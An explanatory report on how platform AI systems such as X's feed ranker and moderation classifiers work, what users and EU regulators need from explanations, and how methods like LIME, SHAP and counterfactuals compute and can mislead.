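# Explainability of AI systems on online platforms: what users and regulators need, and whether current models can provide it

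## The systems, and who asks for an explanation

Online platforms use AI to rank feeds, remove posts, suspend accounts, score sellers and drivers, and answer search queries. An explanation, here, is an answer that lets a given audience understand such a system well enough for a given purpose. A system is explainable if someone can produce explanations of it and others can check them. Most of these systems are hard to explain because they use machine learning. Engineers fit a model, a very large set of numbers, to records of what people did in the past, instead of writing out the rules for ranking a post. Users, courts and regulators still ask for explanations, and European law now requires several kinds.

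The explanation anyone can reasonably ask for depends on how the systems work. The feed is the best one to start with because outsiders know the most about it.

### How a feed is made

A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items in a user's feed. The large platforms build theirs similarly, according to a comparison of five of them by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. Each system gathers candidate posts, ranks them and assembles the feed. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to follow because it has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and several times since.

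A platform holds far more posts than a model could score in the moment before a feed loads, so a quick, rough step first narrows them down to a set of candidates. X's software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, it turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's, according to the notes to its code (X, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline and put the number of candidates at about 1,700.

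A model then estimates how the user would react to each candidate post. On X, it assigns a probability to each of fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. Roughly speaking, it bases these estimates on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Since January 2026, X has used a transformer for this, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It is adapted from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The predictions are useful in aggregate, but each one is weak. According to an essay on recommendation algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. An accurate explanation of why one post appeared will therefore often be a small difference between small probabilities.

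Weights turn the predictions into a score:

score = sum of (weight of each reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

People at the company set the weights. A like carries 0.5, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through the code. A reply used to carry 13.5, and the weights that X published in August 2026 cut this to 5.0, a change that researchers test in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Two posts with invented probabilities show how much can hang on such a change, counting only likes and replies:

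| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 30% | 0.5% | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Post A ranks higher under the old weight and post B under the new one. The model's predictions are the same in both columns, so the order changed only because someone edited the weight.

Published weights are also easy to misread. JOPR explains that the weight of −234 for a report multiplies the chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports the post has already received. A claim that circulated about this weight, that one report cancels 468 likes, is therefore wrong.

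Fixed rules handle the steps before and after scoring. Before scoring, filters remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. After scoring, the software lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The 2025 code multiplies the latter by 0.75 unless live settings override that figure. The software then takes the highest-scoring posts and runs a final check for spam, violence and gore. Advertisements go around the ranked posts, and platforms may add other content too. Leaked TikTok documents describe "heating", in which the company pushes chosen videos into feeds until they reach a set number of views.

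### What the model predicts and what the company wants

The model predicts users' reactions, and the company sets the objective by deciding which reactions count and how much. People who ask what "the algorithm" wants tend to conflate the model's predictions with the company's objective.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time. The company ultimately cares about revenue and users who come back, but nobody can measure what a single ranking decision does for revenue next year, so engineers choose a stand-in they can observe at once, such as clicks or watch time. How a platform sells advertising also affects the choice. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute comparison, YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers per view, while Facebook and X more often charge for actions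 such as a click or a purchase. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that may pull a platform's recommendations away from disinterested advice, from sponsored placement to ideological influence.

"Why am I seeing this?" therefore has at least two correct answers on X. One is that the model gave a high probability to a reply from this user. The other is that X weights a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like. Explaining the prediction further requires examining the model's internals, but X can explain the weighting by disclosing the weights it gives to replies and likes, whether voluntarily or because it is obliged to.

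Knowing a system's objective is not enough to predict its effects. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, reshares and other interactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Facebook said it aimed to favour friends and family over media and brands. By 2019 the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Although the formula could be written on one line, its designers had not foreseen what it would do once millions of people adapted to it.

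### Systems that judge posts and people, and systems that answer

A moderation classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a post breaks a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. The platform sets thresholds for acting on that estimate. If the probability is above a high threshold, the software may remove the post. If it is only above a lower one, the software may hide the post behind a warning or show it to fewer people. Lowering a threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. According to JOPR's reading of the code, X applies more filters to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows, because a false alarm about a followed account hides something the user asked for.

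Demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people, is hard for the post's author to detect because reach varies so much anyway. Even a small demotion can greatly reduce a post's reach. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% made almost no difference to its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on the simulated network, but they show why an author cannot infer the size of a penalty from its result.

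Other systems score accounts. A fraud model might combine sign-in patterns, payment history and complaints into a risk score, and suspend any account above a certain level. Delivery and ride-hailing companies score workers and use the scores to assign jobs. X's 2025 code contains a formula that scores each account's reputation from 0 to 100. These systems use mathematics similar to a moderation classifier's, but a mistake can leave someone without an income.

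A chatbot uses a large language model, which builds an answer one word or part of a word at a time, computing at each step which continuations are likely given the text so far. An AI search service first retrieves web pages and then has such a model write an answer from them. This new text can contain claims that none of the pages make. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI-written search summaries that falsely tied two publishers to scams, Techdirt reported. The summaries had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked sources made. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, which a list of search results would not have been.

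### Where the opacity comes from

Observers disagree about how hard these systems are to understand. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay holds that recommendation algorithms are simple to understand and that company secrecy is a separate problem. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that decisions at X are becoming impossible for even its own engineers to understand. Both can be right, because the pipeline is simple enough to describe on a page, but the step that produces the probabilities is not.

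That step consists of *learned parameters*, which are numbers set during training rather than chosen by a person. Meta (2026) describes advertising models that scale to about a trillion parameters. Even a much smaller model may sort films by something close to genre without giving the groups readable labels. X reports that its engineers have removed every hand-written feature from the ranking of posts, so a reader can learn less about the ranking from the code. Leibniz-HBI, a media-research institute in Hamburg, concludes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that a bias that might once have appeared in the code now lies in the trained model.

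Personalisation means there is no single feed to explain, and a user who generalises from their own feed will often be wrong. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 audit of X using 1,120 synthetic accounts. The audit found that the algorithmic feed carried 39% more toxic content than the chronological one. The increase was 80% for left-leaning accounts, and there was no significant effect for right-leaning accounts.

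The number of models also makes platforms opaque, though good record-keeping can address at least this kind of opacity. Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, which rank comments and notifications as well as posts. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) says that its engineers could not keep track of the growth, so they built a central register to find out which models were live and what each was for.

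*Constant change* makes explanations outdated. The same Instagram team launches more than ten models a week. Some parts of Meta's ranking models benefit from immediate updates, according to a talk at @Scale (2025), an engineering conference. An explanation of last month's feed may describe a model that nobody can run any more, unless the company kept a copy.

*Secrecy* is the only one of these causes that a company can end by choice. Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where X's 2025 code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. In January 2026 X withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons". It published them in August, in a release that made the public code ten to fifteen times larger, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering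 Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code, and even full disclosure would not make the learned parameters easier to interpret.

### Who asks

Ordinary users ask the least demanding questions. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X announced its August release and said it wanted people to be able to work out whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular content. Few users will spend long on the answer, since little depends on any one post. Companies also benefit from giving explanations, as Netflix and Spotify found that recommendations are more persuasive when they come with a reason.

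People harmed by a decision need a much fuller explanation. Someone who has lost an account, or a publisher that a search summary has linked to fraud, wants reasons specific enough to dispute.

Businesses, creators and workers whom a platform ranks face a different difficulty, because their position depends on what happens in everyone else's feed. Franck and Peitz note that a seller often cannot tell whether a rival's prominence reflects relevance, payment or the platform favouring its own products. *Why didn't more people see it?* (2026) addresses the provider's question directly by training recommenders on film and music data, counting how often each item appears across all users' lists, and fitting a second model to show which kinds of feature account for that exposure.

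Regulators care less about any single decision than about patterns across millions of them, such as a feed that spreads illegal content or harms minors. They want to hold the company accountable, which means making it justify its conduct to a body that can impose consequences. Auditors check a company's claims on behalf of others, and need evidence beyond the company's own description. Independent researchers often discover the problems that regulators later pursue. Some get data from the platforms, while others test the systems from outside.

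Three EU laws shape what these people can demand. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms. The heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people rights when a company makes important decisions about them by automated means alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

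Much of the evidence on explainability is European mainly because of these laws. The DSA requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, submit to audits and open data to vetted researchers, so researchers have documents to study and legal duties to check them against. Where no such law applies, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to release, such as X's code, or on leaks. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's 2018 formula comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen took when she left the company.

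## What counts as an explanation

Published code, leaked documents and the summaries that EU law requires all give outsiders information about a system, but whether that information explains anything depends on who is asking and why. An explanation connects a system, a question about it, an audience and a purpose. "X weights a predicted reply ten times as heavily as a predicted like" is a good explanation for a researcher who wants to know what behaviour the company rewards. The same statement is useless to a user who wants to see less football.

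Definitions that start from the model tend to overlook who an explanation is for. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a blog post on the OECD's AI website, describes explainable AI as the ability of a model to explain its functioning clearly to humans. The models that rank posts cannot do this. People write the explanations, or the software that computes them, with some reader in mind. The blog post adds that what is clear to a data scientist may confuse a judge.

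Galasso (2026), in *Communicative Transparency by Design*, treats an explanation as an act of communication and asks who receives it and what they can do in reply. In one example, an online learning system notifies a student with a cognitive disability that their learning path has changed, citing their "performance profile". The notice may be accurate, but the student does not find out what changed, why, or how to object. Galasso also cites an experiment on short-video platforms by Moon, Kim and Jung (2025), in which features that explained the algorithm or gave users some control over it benefited people who knew a lot about algorithms, but not people who knew little. The experiment measured how transparent and legitimate the platform seemed and how satisfied users were, rather than what they understood, so it is only indirect evidence that the same words can explain a system to one person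 and not to another.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation has succeeded without knowing whom it was for and what they needed it for. Jovanovic and Schmitz (2022), whom Galasso summarises, go further and hold that explainability is a requirement of particular users, not a property of a system. That is too strong, because a ten-line formula is easier to explain than a trillion-parameter model, whoever is asking.

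### Transparency, interpretability and justification

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns its inputs into outputs. A system can have either without the other. Publishing a model's trillion learned parameters would make it transparent, but nobody could follow how they produce an output. Engineers can easily follow a ten-line scoring formula that their company keeps secret from users. Even if the company published that formula, it would not explain a score to someone who cannot find out which of their own data went into it.

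When asked for an explanation, people often give a justification instead, which is an account of why the outcome is right. Suppose a classifier removes a post that threatens a neighbour, and the platform tells the author that threats break its rules. That is a good justification, but it may be a bad explanation, because the classifier might have reacted to a slang word that appears in many threats. It would then also remove a joke containing the same word.

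A removal can also be explained without being justified. Suppose a classifier removes a cancer charity's photograph of a breast examination, and an engineer traces the removal to the training examples, in which bare skin appeared almost only in pornography. This fully explains the removal and shows that it was wrong. Accountability requires a platform to defend its removals and also to explain what caused them, since justification alone would not reveal the problem with the slang word.

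### What the question is about

Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an explanation of the whole system global. On X, a local explanation might be that the user often replies to the post's author, and a global one that the feed favours posts likely to draw replies. Neither can replace the other. The audit that found X's algorithmic feed more toxic than the chronological one needed many accounts, because such a pattern does not show up in the explanation of any single post. But the audit does not explain why a particular user saw a stranger's insult at the top of their feed.

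The difference between what a model predicts and what a company chooses also matters outside feeds. Suppose a fraud model gives an account a risk score of 0.83, mainly because of sign-ins from two countries on one day, and the company suspends every account above 0.80. An explanation of the model would cover the sign-ins, but no research into the model's internals would reveal that a manager chose 0.80 to cut fraud losses, or that the account would not have been suspended with a limit of 0.90.

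An explanation can also be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output, or merely convincing. After X released new code in January 2026, users quickly posted explanations of what the feed rewards. One post recommending conversation drew more than 350,000 views, Engadget reported, and another warned that switching topics hurts an account's reach. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from what X released. The advice may be right, but its readers couldn't tell. To check whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to experiment on the model, for instance by changing an input that the explanation names and recording whether the output changes.

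### Published source code

Source code looks like the most thorough explanation a platform could give. When Twitter first published its feed code in March 2023, Musk wrote that any interested person would be able to determine, "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (Bekavac and Mayer). Whether people can do this is a fair test of everything the company has released since.

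| Release | What the company published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for many parts of the feed and, separately, the weights on reactions | The trained models, the training data, the advertising code, and code for detecting most kinds of rule-breaking |
| 2025 | An updated version of that code | Models, services, lists or settings in thirteen places |
| January 2026 | Code for the new transformer-based ranking | The weights on reactions, the trained model and the training data |
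| May 2026 | A small trained model that anyone can run, and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements | The full-size model and the weights on reactions |
| August 2026 | The weights on reactions, more of the filters, and the model's configuration | The full-size model and the instructions for a spam classifier |

The releases have been less regular than Musk promised. In January 2026 he said X would publish new code every four weeks with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The first update listed in X's notes is dated 15 May.

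When Twitter published some of its code in 2023, it said it was withholding the trained models and training data to protect users' safety and privacy. Sol Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) called the code highly redacted but found no sign that the published parts were fake. According to X's notes, the code lacks a top-level build file, which engineers would use to assemble the parts into one working program.

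In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that outsiders could not run the system without the trained models, which Twitter had not released. They therefore could not find out why a certain post reached a certain user or why some kinds of content spread further than others. He considers the missing data even more important than the missing code, because the data contain the patterns in users' behaviour. Two models that learn from the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two that learn from different data with the same algorithm.

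Since May 2026, outsiders have been able to run a small model that ranks posts. *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post on the August code, reports that this model has two layers and that X's documentation describes the live model as larger without giving its size. Outsiders therefore have no reason to expect the small model to produce the ranking that X's users get.

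Readers of the code have still learned a good deal, mostly about decisions people at X made. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns that this did not mean two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users respond. In the August 2026 code, Onyx Digital Intelligence found a detector for coordinated spam in replies. It skips conversations started by anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers, as well as replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and officials. X had not mentioned these exemptions in its announcement.

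Researchers have also used the code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes a reconstruction of the 2023 pipeline in which the researchers could test the later cut in the reply weight. The published material was enough to start work on a question about the effect of a weight.

Some of the most useful facts did not require a code release. Twitter had to publish the 2023 weights separately because staff adjust them too often to keep them in the code. Narayanan points out that the company could have announced the boost for subscribers without releasing any code.

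The code explains only part of how the spam detector works. A language model flags replies as suspected spam, fixed rules confirm or discard each flag, and a confirmed reply gets a score of zero and a label. X withheld the instructions it gives the language model, to make them harder to game. X now shows some users the labels on their own posts, but a user who finds the spam label cannot look up what the language model was told to look for.

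Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggests users give the code and their account data to a chatbot and ask it what affects their posts. This may well help people who cannot read code. But the chatbot would not have the full-size model either, so its account of why one post ranked low would be partly a guess. X's releases therefore fail Musk's test. They provide transparency and explain some of the company's choices to people who can read code, but they do not explain to a user why a single post ranked as it did.

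### A true list of 200 factors

Suppose a platform gives its users a true and complete list of the 200 factors that affect their feed, but doesn't say how much each one matters. The list is enough for a user to check whether the platform uses their location, or for a lawyer to check for an input that the law forbids.

A list of ranking factors does not tell users why they see one post and not another, which is usually what they want to know. For example, X changed the weight its ranking gives to replies. That change can reverse the order of two posts, but a list reading "likes, replies" would have been true both before and after it. The list therefore cannot explain why one post ranks above the other.

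Adding the weights would help less than one might expect, because each weight multiplies a probability. X's weight for a report (−234) is hundreds of times larger than its weight for a like (0.5), but the effect on a post's score also depends on how likely each is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a report. The like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.002. If an offensive post has the same chance of a like but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a report, the report subtracts 0.234, far more than the like adds. How much a factor matters varies from post to post, and no single ranking of the 200 factors would be right for every user. An explanation of why one post ranked above another would have to name the few factors on which the two posts differed most.

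### A false story that helps people predict

A platform might tell a user, "You see cycling posts because we know you are a cycling fan." Taken literally, this could well be false. The model computes probabilities from lists of numbers, and perhaps nothing in it corresponds to being a cycling fan. But the statement lets the user correctly predict that fewer cycling posts will appear if they stop opening them. For someone who only wants to steer their feed, that makes it an explanation, although it is not faithful to how the model works.

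A proposed explanation can correctly predict what a system does but not how it will respond to a change, which is harder to predict. For example, a marketplace might put sponsored listings, and only those, on its first page but tell sellers that new listings rank higher. Suppose 90 of 100 new listings happen to be sponsored, and 10 of 100 old ones are. A seller who guesses from age alone which listings are on the first page will be right 180 times out of 200. But a seller who takes down an old listing and reposts it as new, without paying, gains nothing. The marketplace's explanation also omits that sellers are paying for their position, which a competition authority would care about.

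Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a story is good enough. The cycling story is good enough because the user can act on it and get the expected result. The marketplace story misleads sellers who act on it, and it would mislead a regulator even if no seller acted on it. A company that wants an authority to judge its conduct has to describe what actually produced the outcome.

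### Who has to explain, and to whom

*Explanations as governance?* (Powell, 2021) examines who should have to explain what, to whom, on platforms. Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, worked with designers of algorithms and used design methods to explore what they could already explain. Powell argues that it can backfire to rely on designers explaining their systems to experts who can assess them.

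When experts find it reassuring to give and receive explanations, their reassurance makes it seem legitimate to hand more decisions to automated systems. Meanwhile, responsibility shifts away from matters the explanations never covered, such as the social setting in which a system operates and the public interest. Powell calls this a "dangerous paradox". It could arise with X's spam detector. An auditor could confirm that the code skips government accounts and that X's engineers can explain every step, and could finish the audit without anyone having asked whether officials should be exempt.

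This warning describes what can happen when an explanation takes the place of a justification. But an explanation can also prompt someone to demand a justification. Onyx Digital Intelligence found the exemption because X had published the code, and could then object that it was a policy decision missing from the announcement.

In *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Kasia Söderlund (2025) distinguishes two meanings of transparency. It can be an ideal, which EU policymakers hope will help make AI trustworthy (lawful, ethical and robust). It can also be a tool, meaning a specific legal duty such as the DSA's requirement to state the main parameters of a recommender system. Söderlund also calls transparency a "floating signifier", a term whose meaning shifts with its context, which makes it easy to invoke the ideal while providing much less. Twitter (now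 X) presented its 2023 code release as the start of "a new era of transparency". On Onyx Digital Intelligence's reading, the DSA's transparency duties do not require platforms to publish source code, so the release went beyond the legal tool in that respect, but it still fell well short of the ideal.

Söderlund examines these duties in the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act for two audiences, individuals and oversight bodies, and concludes that individuals' rights to information remain relevant but cannot make AI trustworthy on their own. Enforcement depends mainly on the authorities, which have legal access to far more information. Powell expects explanations to reassure experts of this kind. Söderlund warns that how well the authorities use their powers depends heavily on their resources, their commitment to enforcement and their independence from political and industry pressure. Powell's argument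 implies that they also have to ask whether a company's objective is acceptable, even when the company has explained it perfectly, and a bigger budget would not ensure that they do.

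## How explanations of a model are computed, and how they mislead

A company that has to describe what produced an outcome can either build a model simple enough for people to read, or build whatever model performs best and run a second program afterwards to compute an explanation, known as a post-hoc explanation. According to Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, post-hoc explanations are appealing because they work for models of any complexity and the company does not have to disclose the model.

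A made-up recommender with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work and why they disagree. It scores a video for a user as follows:

score = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

A is 1 if the user follows the video's creator and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the user has watched similar videos and 0 otherwise. The platform shows the video if the score is above 0.5.

| Follows the creator (A) | Watched similar videos (B) | Score | Does the platform show it? |
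|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | No |
| Yes | No | 0.4 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

Suppose that a user who follows the creator and has watched similar videos sees the video, and asks why.

### Models that people can read

This recommender is built to be readable, so its formula is already an explanation. Anyone can work out the four scores by hand. The last term, 0.4AB, adds to the score only when both facts are true, which is why neither is enough on its own. Other readable models include decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and short lists of if-then rules.

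Models become harder to read as they grow. With 200 inputs, a formula like this one could have 19,900 terms for pairs of inputs alone. Each term would be simple, but nobody could keep them all in mind. Readers also need to understand what the inputs mean. A short formula built from a few of the numbers that X uses to match posts to users would still be unreadable.

Even the toy formula doesn't fully determine how much of the score came from following the creator. Clearly 0.3 of it did, but the 0.4 required both facts, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Post-hoc methods that assign credit to inputs differ largely in how they treat that 0.4.

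### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Now suppose that the formula is secret, or too long to read, and that all anyone can do is enter inputs and see scores. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, builds a simple model that imitates the real one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the steps:

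1. Create many altered versions of the case, such as the same user without the follow.
2. Run the model on each version and record the score.
3. Give each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the real case.
4. Find the weighted sum of the inputs that best matches the recorded scores, counting close versions more.
5. Report the few inputs with the largest coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

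Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

Here f is the model, zᵢ is an altered version of the real case, w·zᵢ is the simple model's score for it and πᵢ is its weight. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes the less useful ones to zero and keeps the explanation short. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between zᵢ and the real case. Someone has to choose σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

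The toy recommender has only four possible versions of a user. If σ is large enough that all four count about equally, the best fit gives 0.5 to following the creator and 0.3 to watching similar videos. This assumes the simple model has a constant term and ignores the penalty on coefficients. If σ is very small, the figures approach 0.7 and 0.5, because close to the real case, removing either fact also removes the whole 0.4.

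With hundreds of inputs, LIME cannot test every altered version of a case, so it draws a random sample, and two runs on the same case may produce different explanations. LIME also works poorly with yes-or-no outputs. If a fraud model would still suspend an account after any small change, every altered version gets the same answer, and the simple model LIME fits has no differences to learn from. Yadav and colleagues' variant, BorderLIME, looks for the nearest version with a different outcome and runs LIME around that version instead.

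### SHAP: dividing the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The team members are the inputs. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is some other case to compare with, and switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones. Each switch changes the score by some amount. That amount depends on which inputs switched earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The average is the input's Shapley value:

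φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input i. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in S. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The baseline is a user who doesn't follow the creator and hasn't watched similar videos, with a score of 0.1. If we change following first, it adds 0.3, and watching then adds 0.5. If we change watching first, it adds 0.1, and following then adds 0.7. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.5 for following and 0.3 for watching. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the baseline score and the actual score of 0.9. Shapley values always add up to this difference, but LIME's coefficients may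 not.

The baseline could instead be someone who has watched similar videos but does not follow the creator, and who scores 0.2. The real user has also watched similar videos, so switching that input does not change the score. Following the creator therefore gets a credit of 0.7, and watching similar videos gets 0.

Both calculations are right, because each uses a different comparison. One compares the user with somebody who has no connection to the video, and the other with people who watch such videos but did not see this one. A user who asks only "why?" has not said which comparison they mean.

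In practice, SHAP often uses a reference dataset (a collection of cases) instead of a single baseline. Bordt and colleagues show how much the choice of dataset matters with a small example of two groups, which could stand for men and women applying for credit. They explained the same decision twice, comparing the person once with their own group and once with everybody. Changing the comparison moved almost all the attribution from one input to the other.

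Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with every added input. Fast exact methods exist for some models, such as those built from decision trees, but others need approximations that rely on random sampling. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from credit scoring in which two runs with different random numbers produce different sets of important inputs.

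### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The video in the toy example has two such explanations: the platform would not have shown it if the user did not follow the creator (the score would be 0.2), or if the user had not watched similar videos (0.4). Researchers call these two explanations irreducible, meaning they contain no unnecessary change. An explanation that combined both changes would also be true, but it would not be irreducible, because either change alone is enough.

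Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* that counterfactuals explain a decision, whereas LIME and SHAP explain a score. Suppose the platform lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. The Shapley values would stay the same, because the threshold doesn't affect the score. But without the viewing history the score would be 0.4, so the platform would still show the video. The viewing history would keep its credit of 0.3 even though it made no difference to the outcome. Similarly, a rejected applicant who acts on a list of credited inputs can waste effort on changes that don't affect the decision.

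For a real recommender, a program has to search for the counterfactual. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds a small part of a user's history whose removal would push an item out of the top five or ten. The removal may also lower the scores of other items, so an item can stay on the list even if its score falls. When the researchers required only that the item's score drop below that of the last item on the list, about 30% of the explanations were wrong because the item stayed on the list.

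Černý and colleagues also argue that a good counterfactual should be plausible. Suppose someone gave *Pulp Fiction* four stars and gets a recommendation for *Kill Bill*. "You would not have seen this if you had given *Pulp Fiction* three stars" is more useful than the same sentence with one star, a rating this person would have been unlikely to give. But plausible counterfactuals tend to require more changes. On data from the review site Yelp, requiring the altered history to be at least as typical as that of the median user raised the average number of changes from about 1.7 to 4.2. The search took a median of 11 seconds, which is fast enough to answer a user's request but too slow to run for every item in every feed. Černý and colleagues quote an EU judgment that suggests this kind of explanation.

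A counterfactual explanation describes the model, so it holds only until the model changes. Greene and colleagues imagine a job applicant who spends years at business school, following the advice in an explanation. The company then rejects the applicant again because it has since updated the model. On a feed whose models change every week, such advice would become outdated far sooner.

### Several correct answers

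The toy user could receive any of these explanations:

| Method | The choice behind it | Credit for following the creator | Credit for watching similar videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | All versions count equally | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| LIME | The closest versions dominate | nearly 0.7 | nearly 0.5 |
| SHAP | Compare with someone who does neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SHAP | Compare with a viewer of similar videos | 0.7 | 0 |
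| SHAP | Compare with a follower of the creator | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | Either single change | Without it, no video | Without it, no video |

None of these explanations contains an error, although one assigns no credit to the user's viewing history and another assigns none to the follow. So someone has to choose among them, usually the company that runs the model.

The number of possible explanations grows with the number of inputs. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of German credit records with 20 inputs and found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Some explanations are still wrong. For the toy formula, an explanation that cited the user's age would be wrong whatever the method and baseline, because the formula does not use age.

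### Faithfulness, stability and simplicity

Researchers comparing explanation methods most often look at faithfulness to what produced the output, stability and simplicity. *Stability* is the degree to which similar cases, or repeated runs on one case, get similar explanations. *Simplicity* is how little the reader has to take in. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful explanation, in which a credit decision is attributed to "employment stability" although the model does not use it. TikTok has also given some users inaccurate reasons. The properties can conflict. "You saw this because you follow the creator" is simpler than the toy formula but less faithful, because it leaves out half of what mattered.

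*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) uses these properties to rank ten methods by how well they might serve the AI Act's explanation duties. It covers methods that appeared in at least ten of thirty recent surveys and scores each from 1 to 5 on several aspects of each property. It divides faithfulness into three parts: citing only inputs that matter, missing none that matter, and covering the model's whole rationale.

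| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness (only what matters / nothing missed / whole rationale) | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | A readable tree that imitates the model | 2 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| RuleFit | Weighted if-then rules | 3 / 3 / 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 4 / 4 / 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PDP | A curve of the average output as one input varies | 3 / 3 / 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
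| ICE | The same curve for each case | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| LIME | Coefficients for one case | 2 / 2 / 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP | Shares of credit | 5 / 5 / 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | A short rule that usually guarantees the output | 4 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| CEM | The least that must be present or absent | 5 / 3 / 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| DiCE | A varied set of counterfactuals | 5 / 3 / 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

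These scores are judgements rather than experimental results. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for estimates, then compared them with the research literature and changed every one. They say the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

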